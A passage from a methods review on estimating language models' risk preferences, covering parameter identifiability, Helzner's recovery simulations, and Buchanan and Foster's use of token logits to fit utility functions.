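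Ge and colleagues acknowledge identifiability issues and search limits, and advise readers to rely on robust qualitative comparisons. Their main comparison, between reasoning and conversational models, is reliable because the difference is visible in the raw choices without any fitting. Their remark that people and most of the language models have similar risk preferences shouldn't be trusted in the same way, since it depends on the estimates of 0.87 and 0.79 and no longer holds with 0.04 and 0.13. The similarity may also result from the choice problems used. Several conversational models have an α just below 0.9 and a γ near 0.8, and close to those values problems 2 and 3 become exact ties, which makes it easy for a fit to reproduce inconsistent choices.

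### What a full recovery test found

Jeff Helzner's *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* tested its estimation method much more thoroughly before applying it to language models. Its chooser maximises expected utility with logit noise. The choice problems do not state probabilities, so the method has to estimate the utility of each outcome, the sensitivity φ, and the chooser's beliefs, which it infers from features of each option.

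In simulations with a few dozen choices, the method recovered φ well but did not separate beliefs from utilities. An option's expected utility is a sum of beliefs multiplied by utilities, so an error in one can offset an error in the other.

Stating the probabilities should solve this, and Helzner proves that it makes the utilities identifiable if the gambles are varied enough. In his simulations, though, it barely improved the estimates. He compared two simulated studies of 50 choices each, one without stated probabilities and one with stated probabilities in half the problems. Over 100 simulations, stating the probabilities narrowed the intervals for the utilities by 0.8% and left the average error unchanged. He had not optimised the gambles for this purpose and expects better ones to help.

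For φ, by contrast, doubling the number of choices from 25 to 50 cut the error by 27%, while replacing half of the 50 with stated-probability gambles made no detectable difference. The 25 additional choices were new problems, so this result doesn't show that repeating the same problems would help.

Helzner also ran simulation-based calibration with 999 simulated data sets, and every parameter passed. The check tests each parameter separately, so it cannot detect a trade-off between beliefs and utilities. He points out that even a joint version would have missed the problem, because a wide and strongly correlated distribution can be perfectly calibrated.

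In the application, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose which insurance claims to investigate and which urn gambles to take. Each model made 300 choices per task at each of five temperatures. GPT-4o's φ fell as the temperature rose in both tasks, and this result held under three changes to the prior. Claude's φ showed no clear trend. In the insurance task, however, the smallest effect the study could reliably have detected in Claude was larger than the effect it found in GPT-4o, so the two models may not differ.

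More answers would not have revealed the models' beliefs. The 30 claims or gambles in each task provide at most 29 independent differences in expected utility, but the beliefs have 64 free parameters in one task and 96 in the other.

The trade-off between beliefs and utilities also arises in prospect theory, with decision weights in place of beliefs. Stating the probabilities is a less effective remedy there, because prospect theory does not assume, as Helzner's model does, that the chooser uses them as given. φ may also be harder to recover, because Helzner's utilities always run from 0 to 1, whereas the scale of x^α changes with α unless the researcher standardises the values.

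Priors also only partly solve the problem of complete separation, because they keep the estimate of φ finite but then determine its upper end. Suppose a model's choices rule out every φ below 3 and fit all higher values equally well. The prior from Helzner's simulations would give a median φ of about 4.4, and the prior from his insurance task would give about 20.

### Reading token probabilities

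When a language model's weights are public, a researcher can calculate the exact log-odds from the logits of the answer tokens, even for choices that look deterministic. If the logit for A exceeds the logit for B by 12, the model would answer B about once in 160,000 samples. If the gap is 20, it would answer B about once in 500 million. Ten thousand samples would probably contain only A in both cases, but the logits would still differ, so reading them restores the graded information that complete separation removes.

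Buchanan and Foster did this with seven open models. They chose 680 pairs of portfolios that varied return and risk as independently as possible, and regressed the logit gaps on the differences in return and risk. With 680 measurements and only two parameters, they could also check how well their utility function fit each model. It explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the logit gaps.

Buchanan and Foster also ran a recovery test on a real language model, which is better evidence than a simulated chooser. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to have a known risk aversion, then estimated it from pairs that the model had not seen in training. With a target of 0.0001 the estimate was 0.000087, and with a target of 0.0045 it was 0.00456. They state that both targets lie within the 95% intervals, but by their own standard errors, the estimates are about 4 and 3.5 standard errors from the targets. The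 training may have missed its targets slightly, and the estimates are close enough for most purposes. Still, they had trained the model to obey the formula that they then fitted, so the test provides little evidence about a model that follows some other rule.

Exact log-odds cannot distinguish parameter values that predict exactly the same choices. In loss-only gambles, the log-odds still depend on φλ alone, and three problems provide only three numbers. Where parameters trade off only approximately, exact log-odds remove sampling error, but the estimates then depend on how closely the model follows the equations. In the two problems from Olschewski and colleagues, the log-odds are 1.03 and 0.53 for the chooser with α = 0.8, and 1.07 and 0.52 for the one with α = 1.2. A departure from prospect theory of only 0.04 in the log-odds could therefore change the estimate from risk aversion to risk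 seeking.

Real departures are much larger. When Buchanan and Foster offered Qwen3-14B two identical portfolios, it typically favoured the first by odds of roughly 2,000 to 1, a logit gap of about 7.6. They presented every pair in both orders because averaging over the two removes this bias if it adds the same amount to every choice. Adding a third portfolio that was clearly worse than both also changed the odds between the original two in every model. The models ranked portfolios consistently, but the strength of their preferences depended on which other portfolios were offered, and an estimate from logits relies on that strength.

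The method is also hardest to apply to the models where it would help most. Buchanan and Foster required a one-token answer with no reasoning, and providers of closed models often withhold the logits. When a model reasons first, the researcher has to go back to sampling complete answers. If those answers all agree, the researcher can learn more about α, γ or λ only by asking about a different gamble.
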